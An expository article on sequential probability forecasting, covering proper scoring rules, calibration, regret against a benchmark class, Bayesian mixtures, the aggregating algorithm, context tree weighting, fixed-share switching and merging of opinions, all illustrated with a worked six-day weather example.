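# Building one probability forecaster that no predictor in a large class beats

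## The forecasting game and how forecasts are scored

Sequential probability forecasting means stating, before each event in a series, how probable that event is given everything seen so far. A weather service does this when it publishes tomorrow's chance of rain every evening, and so does a compression program that predicts each symbol of a file before encoding it. Statisticians, information theorists and computer scientists devote much of their work on this problem to whether a single method can do almost as well as the best one in a large collection, whatever events occur, when nobody knows beforehand which will be best. Such a method exists for many collections.

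The *forecaster* is the single method, a *predictor* is any one of its rivals, and the *benchmark class* is the collection of rivals. The forecaster and the predictors are all rules for producing probabilities, and the mathematics is the same whether a person, a formula or a computer carries out the rule.

### The protocol

Every step $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ has the same moves:

1. Information arrives. It includes all earlier outcomes, and it may include anything else that bears on the event, such as today's air pressure.
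2. The forecaster states a probability $p_t$, between 0 and 1, that the event will happen.
3. The outcome $y_t$ becomes known: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not.

Vovk (2009), in *Prequential probability*, writes this as a game between two players, Forecaster and Reality, in a framework that the statistician A. P. Dawid introduced. The protocol puts no condition on Reality, so the outcomes may come from a random process, a list written beforehand, or an opponent who has watched the earlier forecasts. Versions of the game differ on how much such an opponent sees. In Vovk's, Reality moves after seeing $p_t$, whereas Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, have both sides move at once, and this difference matters a great deal for calibration.

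Suppose the weather over six days is wet, wet, dry, wet, wet, dry, which we write as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. We compare two predictors of rain. *Steady* gives a probability of 0.7 every day. *Pattern* gives 0.9, except after two wet days in a row, when it gives 0.1.

### A forecasting rule is a distribution over sequences

Suppose past outcomes are the only information. Then a forecaster is a rule that turns every possible history into a probability, and such a rule already contains a probability for every whole sequence. To get it, multiply together the probabilities that the rule gives, step by step, to what happened:

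$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t^{\,y_t}(1-p_t)^{1-y_t}.$$

Steady assigns the six-day sequence a probability of $0.7^4 \times 0.3^2$, about 0.022, and Pattern assigns it $0.9^6$, about 0.53. Each predictor's products sum to 1 over all 64 possible six-day sequences, as the values of a probability distribution must. Forecasts can be recovered from sequence probabilities, because the forecast after some history is the probability of that history followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the history alone.

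If a rule ever gives a forecast of 0 or 1, some histories have probability zero. Recovering the rule's forecasts after those histories from the distribution would require dividing by zero, so two rules that differ only there share one distribution. Vovk notes that the match between rules and distributions is one-to-one when every forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1 and every finite history has positive probability.

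So a forecasting rule and a random process that generates data are the same kind of mathematical object. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) begins the theory with this point. The formula is the same whether we read Pattern as a rival forecaster or as a hypothesis about how the weather works.

A forecaster that uses air pressure as side information needs probabilities for rain given the air pressure but none for the air pressure itself, which is slightly less than a full distribution. *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin, 2025) treats forecasting both with and without side information. The version without it is the special case in which the information at each step consists of the past outcomes.

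### Log loss and the Brier score

*Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

$$-y_t\ln p_t-(1-y_t)\ln(1-p_t).$$

On any given day, one of the two terms is zero. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total over $n$ steps is $-\ln P(y_1,\dots,y_n)$, the negative logarithm of the product above. Over the six days, Steady's total is 3.83 and Pattern's is 0.63. The difference of 3.20 is the logarithm of 24.6, because Pattern gave the actual weather 24.6 times the probability that Steady gave it. Jia and colleagues point out that data compression, gambling and the training of large language models to predict the next token all lead to this sum. Log loss has no upper limit. A forecaster that gives probability 0 to something that then happens has an infinite total, which later successes can't reduce.

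The *Brier score* is the squared difference $(p_t-y_t)^2$, summed or averaged over steps. It never exceeds 1 per step. Here is the sum for the six days:

| Day | Outcome | Steady | Squared error | Pattern | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
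| 6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 1.34 | | 0.06 |

The score was introduced by Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that forecasters would try to improve their scores by stating something other than what they believed. His remedy added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones. In his worked example, rain fell on three of ten occasions and the forecaster's average score was 0.19 (0.095 in today's form). Stating 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, the best possible result for a constant forecast, but no forecaster could know in advance that 0.3 was the right constant to choose.

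What Brier wanted is now called a *proper scoring rule*. If a forecaster believes the true probability is $q$, a proper rule makes the expected loss lowest when the forecaster states $q$; under a strictly proper rule no other number does as well. For the Brier score the check takes one line:

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only at $p=q$. Under log loss, the extra expected loss from stating $p$ instead of $q$ is $q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also zero only at $p=q$. Absolute error, $|p-y|$, can reward stating a probability other than $q$. With $q=0.7$ its expected value is $0.7-0.4p$, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% minimizes expected loss by stating $p=1$.

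In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, with giving the first clear statement of the modern definition of a proper scoring rule in 1956. They also warn that proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, even with unlimited data. Suppose it rains on nine days in ten. A forecaster who always states 1 averages 0.1 on the Brier score, where lower is better, and one who always states 0.5 averages 0.25. Log loss reverses the order, because the first forecaster's total becomes infinite on the first dry day. The choice of rule has practical consequences for participants on public forecasting platforms, since Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

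### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the days that get a 30% chance of rain, 30% turn out wet. To measure the failure, sort the days by the probability stated, compare the number of wet days in each group with the number the forecasts implied, and add up the discrepancies:

$$\sum_{\alpha}\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=\alpha}(y_t-p_t)\Bigr|.$$

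The outer sum runs over the probabilities that the forecaster used. Many papers divide the total by the number of steps. Steady has one group, with four wet days against an expected 4.2, so its error is 0.2. Pattern has two groups. It rained on all four days with a forecast of 0.9, against an expected 3.6, and on neither of the two days with a forecast of 0.1, against an expected 0.2, so its error is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

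Steady is therefore the better calibrated of the two, but has a Brier score 22 times worse. Six days is a tiny sample, but more data would not remove this mismatch between calibration and score. A forecaster who stated exactly 2/3 every day would be perfectly calibrated on this record and still have a total Brier score of 1.33. Brier saw the problem in his own data. He wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to judge how useful the forecasts are, because one also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

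Calibration error isn't a proper score either. Suppose the true chance of rain is different every day, and over many days the chances are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. If a forecaster states the true chance each day, every day forms its own group, and the error grows in proportion to the number of days. If the forecaster always states 0.5, all the days fall in one group, where the discrepancies mostly cancel, and the error grows only like the square root of that number. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds that the smoothed versions of calibration error proposed by other researchers also reward uninformative forecasts.

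Those smoothed versions exist because tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly change the plain sum. In Ji and Gu's example, a sequence has equally many 0s and 1s and the forecaster always states 1/2, so the error is zero. Shifting each forecast by a different tiny amount raises the error to about half the number of steps, though no user of the forecasts could notice the change. Also, no deterministic forecaster can keep the plain error small on every sequence.

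Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, say that calibration is useful for communication because a listener can take a stated 30% at face value. It is a condition to impose in addition to a good score.

### Why guarantees must be relative

No forecaster has a low loss on every sequence. For any forecaster that uses no randomness, we can build a sequence on which it does badly: it rains whenever the forecaster gives rain a probability below 1/2, and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 1/2, so the Brier score is at least 1/4 per step and the log loss at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A forecaster that always says 1/2 gets exactly these losses on every sequence, so no forecaster can do better in the worst case. Ryabko gives the general form, for outcomes with any finite number of possible values. If the forecaster's only information is past outcomes,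 anyone who knows its rule can write out the whole sequence in advance, without watching the game.

Pattern does badly in an unbroken dry spell. It gives rain a probability of 0.9 every day, so after six days its Brier total is 4.86. The same dry spell is Steady's worst sequence, but Steady's total is only 2.94. A predictor that always gives rain a probability of 0 has a perfect score on this sequence.

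That last predictor shows that a sequence on which one forecaster fails need not be hard to predict. For any forecaster, some predictor outputs exactly the sequence on which that forecaster fails. This also means that no forecaster can stay close to every conceivable predictor on every sequence, so the benchmark class must exclude some predictors.

What remains is a comparison with a class $\mathcal F$ chosen beforehand. Write $f_t$ for a predictor's probability at step $t$ and $\ell$ for the loss, whether log loss or Brier. The forecaster's *regret* after $n$ steps is

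$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell(p_t,y_t)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell(f_t,y_t).$$

The minimum is the total for the best predictor in hindsight, on the same outcomes that the forecaster faced. An infinite class may have no best predictor, in which case the greatest lower bound replaces the minimum. With Steady and Pattern as the class, a forecaster that stated 0.5 on all six days has a Brier total of 1.5 and a regret of 1.44. The usual aim is regret that grows more slowly than $n$ on every sequence, because the average regret per step then shrinks to zero.

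Low regret guarantees good forecasts only if the class contains a good predictor. Suppose the class holds only constant predictors. The best one on the six days always forecasts 2/3 and has a total of 1.33, so a forecaster could have zero regret and still miss everything that Pattern picks up. Perdomo and Recht write that the forecasts are only as good as the baseline, and that nothing can guarantee in advance that the baseline fits the data.

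### Realizable and agnostic

A predictor is also a hypothesis about the data, so a class of predictors supports two kinds of guarantee. In the *realizable* case, we assume that some process in the class generates the outcomes, and the forecaster has to learn its probabilities. In the oldest example, Laplace calculated the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each day as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success and arrived at $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ successes in $n$ trials. These forecasts are guaranteed to converge to the true chance only if his assumption holds, and sunrises are plainly not independent trials.

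In the *agnostic* case, the outcomes may be generated in any way. The class serves only as a set of predictors to compare against, and the guarantee is low regret relative to them. For example, we can aim for a record as good as Pattern's without believing that the weather follows Pattern's rule.

Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction*, separates the assumptions using Markov chains, processes in which the next outcome depends only on the current state. One person may know that the data are Markovian. A second may believe only that some Markov model forecasts them well, which is a weaker assumption because a useful model need not be the true one. A third may know nothing about the data and want only to exploit whatever a Markov model could capture. A forecaster that satisfies the third person also satisfies the other two. If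 the true process belongs to the class, it is one of the rivals, so a forecaster that keeps up with every rival also learns the true process.

The two cases also often use different measures of performance. Work on the realizable case commonly measures the forecaster's expected log loss minus that of the true process. Nobody can compute this difference from the record, because nobody observes the true probabilities. Regret on a given sequence can be computed from just the stated probabilities and the outcomes. This fits Dawid's *prequential principle*, which holds that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the strategy that produced the forecasts.

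The agnostic guarantee can be strictly harder to achieve. For stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, a forecaster published in 1988 has expected excess log loss per step that goes to zero whichever of them generates the data. But Ryabko proves that when the data may come from any process, no forecaster can do as well as every stationary predictor, even if only long-run average losses are compared. The agnostic problem is solvable for finite-memory processes, which depend on a bounded number of past outcomes. The two cases coincide under a much stricter measure, which requires accurate probabilities for all future events, not just the next one. That measure is too strict for most purposes, because no forecaster meets it even for the class of all coins with an unknown bias.

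## Averaging a list of predictors

On the first morning there is no reason to prefer Steady to Pattern or Pattern to Steady. A forecaster who has both can start from their average and then shift towards whichever does better. Take a finite or countably infinite list of predictors, and give each predictor $f$ a starting weight $w_f>0$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The *mixture* gives each sequence the weighted average of the probabilities that the predictors give it:

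$$M(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_f w_f\,P_f(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

An average of distributions is a distribution, so $M$ is a forecasting rule too. Dividing one sequence probability by another, as in the previous section, gives its forecasts:

$$p_t=\sum_f w_{f,t}\,f_t,\qquad w_{f,t}=\frac{w_f\,P_f(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\sum_g w_g\,P_g(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

Each day, the forecaster predicts with a weighted average of the predictors' forecasts. Every evening, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Much of the literature calls the predictors "experts" and the subject "prediction with expert advice".

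Here is the mixture of Steady and Pattern with equal starting weights:

| Day | Outcome | Steady | Pattern | Pattern's weight that morning | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.563 | 0.813 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.623 | 0.326 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.832 | 0.866 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.891 | 0.165 |

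The second forecast is exactly 0.8125 because the first wet day moved the weights from 1 : 1 to 7 : 9. On the third day the predictors disagree sharply, and the forecast drops to about 0.33. The mixture's total log loss is 1.285, compared with 0.632 for Pattern and 3.835 for Steady, so its regret is 0.653.

### The guarantee for log loss

$M(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms is $w_f P_f(y_1,\dots,y_n)$. So the sum is at least as large as that term:

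$$M(y_1,\dots,y_n)\;\ge\; w_f\,P_f(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns probabilities into total log losses:

$$\text{loss of the mixture}\;\le\;\text{loss of } f+\ln\frac{1}{w_f}.$$

This proves the bound for every sequence and every predictor on the list at once. With $N$ predictors and equal weights, the regret is at most $\ln N$. For Steady and Pattern, this is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, slightly more than the regret of 0.653 in the example. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, point out that the mixture never beats the best predictor on the list (the regret can't be negative), because an average is never larger than its largest member.

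The bound is the same after six days and after six million. Ryabko remarks that the argument is very simple but may take some time to assimilate, because the constant depends only on the starting weight and not on the process that generates the data. When an outcome arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of $f$ by the ratio of the probability $f$ gave the outcome to the probability the mixture gave it. The logarithm of that ratio is the amount by which the mixture's log loss exceeded that of $f$ on that day. The weight of $f$ therefore rises whenever the mixture's loss exceeds that of $f$, and it can't rise above 1, which limits the total regret however many days pass. Pattern's weight went from 0.5 to 0.961 over the six days, so the mixture's regret against Pattern was $\ln(0.961/0.5) = 0.653$.

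A countably infinite list works the same way, except that the weights can't all be equal. For example, the $k$-th predictor can get weight $1/(k(k+1))$. These weights sum to 1, and the mixture's total log loss exceeds the thousandth predictor's by at most $\ln(1{,}001{,}000)\approx 13.8$. Solomonoff's mixture applies this idea to a list that covers every computable predictor.

Whether $\ln N$ is the best possible depends on how different the predictors are. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) reproduces a 1987 argument by the information theorist Shtarkov. Let $S$ be the sum, over all possible sequences, of the largest probability that any predictor gives each sequence. A forecaster that gives every sequence its largest probability divided by $S$ has regret of exactly $\ln S$ on every sequence. Any other forecaster's probabilities also sum to 1, so it gives some sequence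 a lower probability than this and has a larger regret there. So $\ln S$ is the smallest worst-case regret that any method can achieve.

$S$ is at most $N$. For Steady and Pattern over six days, $S$ is about 1.68, so the optimal worst-case regret is 0.517. But Shtarkov's forecaster requires the number of steps in advance, and computing $S$ directly takes a sum over $2^n$ sequences. The mixture needs neither, and its worst-case regret here is less than 0.18 above the optimum.

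### Exponential weights for the Brier score

Under the Brier score, losses are no longer logarithms of probabilities, but we can still shrink a predictor's weight according to its loss. Vovk's aggregating algorithm multiplies the weight of $f$ by $e^{-\eta(f_t-y_t)^2}$ after each outcome, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast predictors lose weight for bad forecasts. With log loss in place of squared error and $\eta=1$, this is Bayes' rule.

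For the Brier score the best rate is $\eta=2$. Each morning, calculate an allowance for each of the two possible outcomes:

$$g_t(y)=-\tfrac12\ln\sum_f w_{f,t}\,e^{-2(f_t-y)^2},\qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

Suppose that the forecaster's squared error never exceeds the allowance for the outcome that occurs. Then the earlier proof goes through with small changes. The allowances are chosen so that their total over $n$ days is

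$$-\tfrac12\ln\sum_f w_f\,e^{-2L_f},$$

where $L_f$ is the total Brier score of $f$. Dropping all but one term from the sum shows that this is at most $L_f+\tfrac12\ln(1/w_f)$. With equal weights, the regret is at most $\tfrac12\ln N$, and again the number of days doesn't appear.

It remains to find a forecast that meets both allowances, since the forecaster doesn't know which outcome is coming. V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, give the formula, which at this rate is

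$$p_t=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl(g_t(0)-g_t(1)\bigr).$$

On the six days it forecasts 0.79, 0.80, 0.39, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.24. Its total Brier score is 0.338 and Pattern's is 0.06, so its regret is 0.278, which is below the bound of $\tfrac12\ln 2\approx 0.347$.

A loss is *mixable* if such a forecast always exists at some positive rate. Mixability depends on the loss being curved. Suppose two predictors with equal weights forecast 0 and 1. Under the Brier score, the allowance is 0.283 for either outcome, and a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of only 0.25. Under absolute error, the allowance is below 1/2 for either outcome, whatever the rate. But a forecast of $p$ has possible errors $p$ and $1-p$, which add up to 1, so they can't both be below 1/2. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) uses the same kind of example to prove that absolute error isn't mixable.

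Without mixability, regret can grow with time. For arbitrary losses between 0 and 1, *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) derives a bound of $\sqrt{n\ln(N)/2}$ for $N$ predictors over $n$ steps, which matches the known worst case. With two predictors and 10,000 steps, this bound is 59, while the Brier bound is still 0.35.

The forecast formula is a little awkward, and it is tempting to take the plain weighted average instead. This is safe only at rates up to 1/2, according to V'yugin and Trunov, and the guarantee is then $2\ln N$, four times as large. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, prove that no method can guarantee less than the aggregating algorithm does. They also extend the algorithm to events with more than two outcomes. (They use Brier's original definition, so their bound is $\ln N$ in place of $\tfrac12\ln N$.)

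They tested the aggregating algorithm on probabilities converted from bookmakers' odds, using eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four for 10,087 tennis matches. In both tests the algorithm's total Brier score stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, although some of the bookmakers did badly. Its largest shortfall in tennis was near the theoretical limit of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$, which is tiny for a total over ten thousand matches. Plain averaging fell behind by about twice as much in tennis, exceeding that limit. In football it did worse than the aggregating algorithm but stayed within the limit of $\ln 8$. The optimal formula therefore improved on plain averaging, but only by about one point of Brier score over four seasons of tennis.

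### Coins of unknown bias

Many natural classes are continuous. The simplest contains every constant predictor, one for each probability $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and each corresponds to a coin with bias $\theta$. We can replace the weighted sum by an integral. With weight spread evenly over all biases, a sequence of $n$ outcomes with $k$ ones gets the probability

$$\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}},$$

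and the forecast after that sequence is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is Laplace's rule from the sunrise problem.

The one-line proof no longer works, because each single bias has weight zero. But the exact formula gives us the regret. The best constant in hindsight is $k/n$, so the regret is

$$\ln(n+1)+\ln\left[\binom{n}{k}\Bigl(\frac kn\Bigr)^k\Bigl(1-\frac kn\Bigr)^{n-k}\right].$$

The bracket is the probability of exactly $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin with bias $k/n$, so it is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most zero. The regret therefore never exceeds $\ln(n+1)$. On the six days, Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability of 1/105, for a log loss of 4.65, compared with 3.82 for the best constant forecast, 2/3.

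This bound grows with time, unlike the bound for a finite list, because longer records distinguish finer differences in bias. After $n$ steps, a coin whose bias is within roughly $1/\sqrt n$ of the best bias has nearly the same log loss as the best coin. These coins together hold about $1/\sqrt n$ of the initial weight, so the average's log loss exceeds the best coin's by about $\ln\sqrt n=\tfrac12\ln n$. The excess is larger when the best bias is near 0 or 1. If every day is wet, only coins with biases within about $1/n$ of 1 do nearly as well as the best coin, and the excess rises to about $\ln n$.

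Krichevsky and Trofimov dealt with this in 1981 by putting more weight near the ends, with density $1/(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)})$. Their forecast is nearly as simple as Laplace's:

$$p_{n+1}=\frac{k+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator moves faster than Laplace's rule. After one wet day it gives a probability of 3/4 for another, while Laplace's rule gives 2/3. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) shows that on every sequence its log loss exceeds that of the best constant probability by at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits, or $\tfrac12\ln n+\ln 2$ in natural logarithms. After a million steps that bound is 7.6 in natural logarithms, compared with 13.8 for Laplace's rule in its worst case. *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (Bhatt and Kim, 2021) notes that $\tfrac12\log n$ is the best possible leading term.

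The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator has the better worst case, but Laplace's rule sometimes has lower regret. On our six days, the regret is 0.83 for Laplace's rule and 1.17 for the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. After six wet days, it is 1.95 for Laplace's rule and 1.49 for the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator.

Some side information is easy to add. If we sort days by whether the air pressure is high or low, we can run one estimator on each group. The regret is then about $\log n$, with $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ for each of the two unknown probabilities. If we don't know how to sort the days but have a finite list of candidate ways, we can also average over the list, as Bhatt and Kim do, which adds the logarithm of the list's length to the regret. Continuous classes that can't be described by so few parameters need other methods.

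### Averaging over trees of past outcomes

Pattern also sorts days, but by past weather. It forecasts 0.9 if yesterday was dry, 0.1 if the last two days were both wet, and 0.9 if yesterday was wet but the day before was dry. This rule is a small tree of yes-or-no questions with three leaves, each with its own probability. A forecaster who knew the tree but not the probabilities could run a Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator at each leaf.

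Usually nobody knows the tree either. The number of trees grows very quickly with depth. There are 5 trees that look back at most two days, 677 for four days, and 458,330 for five. *Context tree weighting*, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the exact mixture over all trees up to a chosen depth $D$ without listing them.

The starting weights make this possible. A tree's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin at each node, starting at the top. On heads the node becomes a leaf, and on tails it splits in two. Nodes at depth $D$ are always leaves. Small trees therefore tend to get more weight than large ones. With $D=5$, Pattern's tree needs two splits and three stops, so its weight is $2^{-5}=1/32$. Equal weights would have given it 1/458,330.

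Now let $K_s$ be the Krichevsky–Trofimov probability of the outcomes on those days whose recent past leads to node $s$, and work upwards from the deepest nodes:

$$B_s=\tfrac12K_s+\tfrac12B_{0s}B_{1s},$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the two nodes below $s$, and $B_s=K_s$ at depth $D$. The first term covers the trees that stop at $s$. Multiplying out the second pairs every subtree on one side with every subtree on the other. The value at the top is the weighted average over all the trees. When a new outcome arrives, it changes only the nodes on a single path from top to bottom, so for $D=5$ the algorithm updates six nodes and has in effect updated 458,330 trees. Veness and colleagues put the work per outcome in proportion to $D$.

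The regret has two parts, one for not knowing the tree and one for not knowing its probabilities. Against a tree with $m$ leaves whose construction takes $c$ coin tosses, it is at most

$$c+m\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac nm+1\right)\text{ bits}$$

once $n\ge m$, provided that the first few outcomes serve only as history. For Pattern's tree over 1,000 days, this is 20.6 bits, or 14.3 in natural logarithms, about 0.014 per day. It holds whatever three probabilities the rival puts at the leaves. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) compares the guarantee with a lower bound due to Rissanen, which also charges half a logarithm per leaf, and the two agree in their leading term.

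Context tree weighting also works well on real files. Veness and colleagues report that an improved version compressed the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection for testing compression programs, to an average of 1.99 bits per byte, about a quarter of the original size. Of the four other methods they list, three did slightly better and one did worse.

### When the best predictor changes

All these guarantees compare the forecaster with one predictor for the whole record. Suppose thirty days of wet, wet, dry weather are followed by a thirty-day drought. When the drought starts, Pattern's weight is about nine million times Steady's. Steady gives each dry day three times the probability that Pattern does, so its weight needs fifteen dry days to catch up. Over the sixty days, the mixture's log loss is 16.7 more than that of a rival that switched from Pattern to Steady when the drought started.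 The theorem still holds, because neither predictor did well over the whole period.

Herbster and Warmuth's *fixed share* algorithm, from 1998, prevents any weight from getting so small. After each Bayesian update, it collects a fraction $\alpha$ of every weight and shares the proceeds equally:

$$w_{f,t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,w'_{f,t}+\frac{\alpha}{N},$$

where $w'_{f,t}$ is the weight after the update. With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary mixture; with $\alpha=1$ the algorithm forgets everything overnight.

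*Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes fixed share as exponential weighting over all schedules, where a schedule assigns a predictor to every day. There are $N^n$ schedules, but the sharing rule averages over all of them with just $N$ weights. Viewed this way, it needs no new proof. Picture a schedule that starts with a random predictor and, each night, has probability $\alpha$ of drawing a new one at random. A particular schedule with $m$ blocks then has a starting weight of at least $N^{-m}\alpha^{m-1}(1-\alpha)^{n-m}$, and the regret to it is at most minus the logarithm of that:

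$$m\ln N+(m-1)\ln\frac1\alpha+(n-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

For the sixty days, with $\alpha=1/59$, this is 6.5, well below the ordinary mixture's 16.7.

However, we chose $\alpha$ knowing there would be one change. Koolen and de Rooij stress that a badly chosen rate adds a penalty proportional to time. If $\alpha=0.1$ and the best predictor never changes, the bound rises by about 0.105 a day. Veness and colleagues avoid this by letting the rate fall as $1/t$. Their bound for $s$ changes is $(s+1)(\ln N+\ln n)$, which gives 9.6 in the example without any tuning. If there are no changes, the extra penalty is only logarithmic in $n$.

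They then used this kind of switching inside the context tree, in place of the fixed half-and-half weights at each node. A small tree often forecasts better early on, when each leaf has little data, and a larger one does better later. On the Calgary Corpus, the change made some compressed files up to 8% smaller, and any increases were about 1%.

Sharing weights also works for losses other than log loss. Koolen and de Rooij extend their results to every mixable loss, including the Brier score. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) proves a bound for squared error that holds over every interval of steps simultaneously, so it applies to recent forecasts even after a long bad period. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) applies fixed share to least-squares regression, where the predictors form a continuous family.

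Sometimes we know in advance when a predictor should be trusted. V'yugin and Trunov forecast electricity demand with predictors trained for particular seasons and times of day. Each predictor has a confidence between 0 and 1, which falls gradually outside its own period. Their algorithm scales each day's regret to a predictor by that day's confidence, so regret to a winter predictor doesn't count in July. The total scaled regret still has a bound that doesn't grow with time.

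### What the average costs

The bounds loosen slowly as the list grows. Doubling the number of predictors adds 0.69 to the log-loss bound and 0.35 to the Brier bound. For a million predictors, the bounds are 13.8 and 6.9. Computation is more of a problem, because the forecaster generally has to run every predictor and update its weight at every step. Context tree weighting and fixed share avoid this only because their trees and schedules have a structure that lets one calculation serve many predictors.

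The guarantee also becomes empty if the list is long enough. Six days have 64 possible records of rain or no rain, and a list could contain 64 predictors, each certain of a different record. One of them will have a perfect score. But the equally weighted mixture gives rain a probability of exactly 1/2 every day, because the predictors that have been right so far are split evenly between rain and no rain. Its log loss is $6\ln2=\ln 64\approx4.16$, so the bound holds with equality. The mixture does no better than forecasting 1/2 every day without using the list.

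## Classes too large to list

We can't list every possible bias of a coin, but Laplace's rule can still learn any of them because it replaces the weighted sum with an integral. The integral requires a class with convenient parameters, which many classes lack, including all stationary processes and all prediction rules that vary continuously with their information. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009) assumes no structure and examines when an arbitrary set of processes has a single forecaster that learns the probabilities of whichever process generates the data. The answer depends on how learning is defined.

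### Two standards of success

Write $\mu$ for the process that generates the outcomes and $\rho$ for the distribution over sequences that the forecaster's rule defines. The strict standard is *total variation*. After each day, compare $\mu$ and $\rho$ on every future event, however remote, and take the largest difference:

$$v_t=\sup_A\bigl|\mu(A\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)-\rho(A\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)\bigr|.$$

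Here $A$ could be "rain tomorrow", "a dry day within the next month" or "rain on exactly 30% of days in the long run". The forecaster succeeds if $v_t$ goes to zero with $\mu$-probability 1.

The lenient standard is *expected average KL divergence*, or average divergence for short:

$$\frac1n D_n(\mu,\rho)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\mu\ln\frac{\mu(y_1,\dots,y_n)}{\rho(y_1,\dots,y_n)}.$$

$D_n$ is the forecaster's expected total log loss over $n$ days minus that of the true process. It equals the expected KL divergence between their forecasts for the next day, summed over the $n$ days. The forecaster succeeds if the average, $D_n/n$, goes to zero, so it can still be badly wrong on some days if those days become rare enough.

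Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether it rains each day, except on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it always rains. If a forecaster gives rain probability 1/2 every day, its divergence from the true process is $\ln2$ on each square-numbered day and zero on the others. The first 10,000 days include 100 square-numbered ones, so the average divergence is about 0.007, and it tends to zero as the number of days grows. However, the total variation distance $v_t$ is always 1, because the event "rain on every square-numbered day from now on" has probability 1 under the true process and 0 under the forecaster's distribution.

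### Merging of opinions

Two older theorems determine when one distribution learns another in total variation. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that $\rho$ learns $\mu$ in this sense if $\mu$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $\rho$, which means that every event with positive probability under $\mu$ also has positive probability under $\rho$. The ratio $\mu(y_1,\dots,y_n)/\rho(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ then converges to a finite positive limit. Later outcomes therefore barely change the ratio, so $\mu$ and $\rho$ must give those outcomes nearly the same probabilities. Blackwell and Dubins called this the merging of opinions. If one person rules out nothing that the other thinks possible, enough shared evidence will bring their probabilities together.

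Kalai and Lehrer proved the converse in 1994. Suppose some event has positive probability under $\mu$ and probability zero under $\rho$. If the event is true, its probability under $\mu$ approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, but its probability under $\rho$ stays at zero.

A mixture over a countable list passes this test for every predictor $f$ on the list. It gives each event at least $w_f$ times the probability that $f$ gives it, so no event possible under $f$ gets probability zero. So if Pattern generates the weather, the mixture of Steady and Pattern learns the probability of every future event, however distant.

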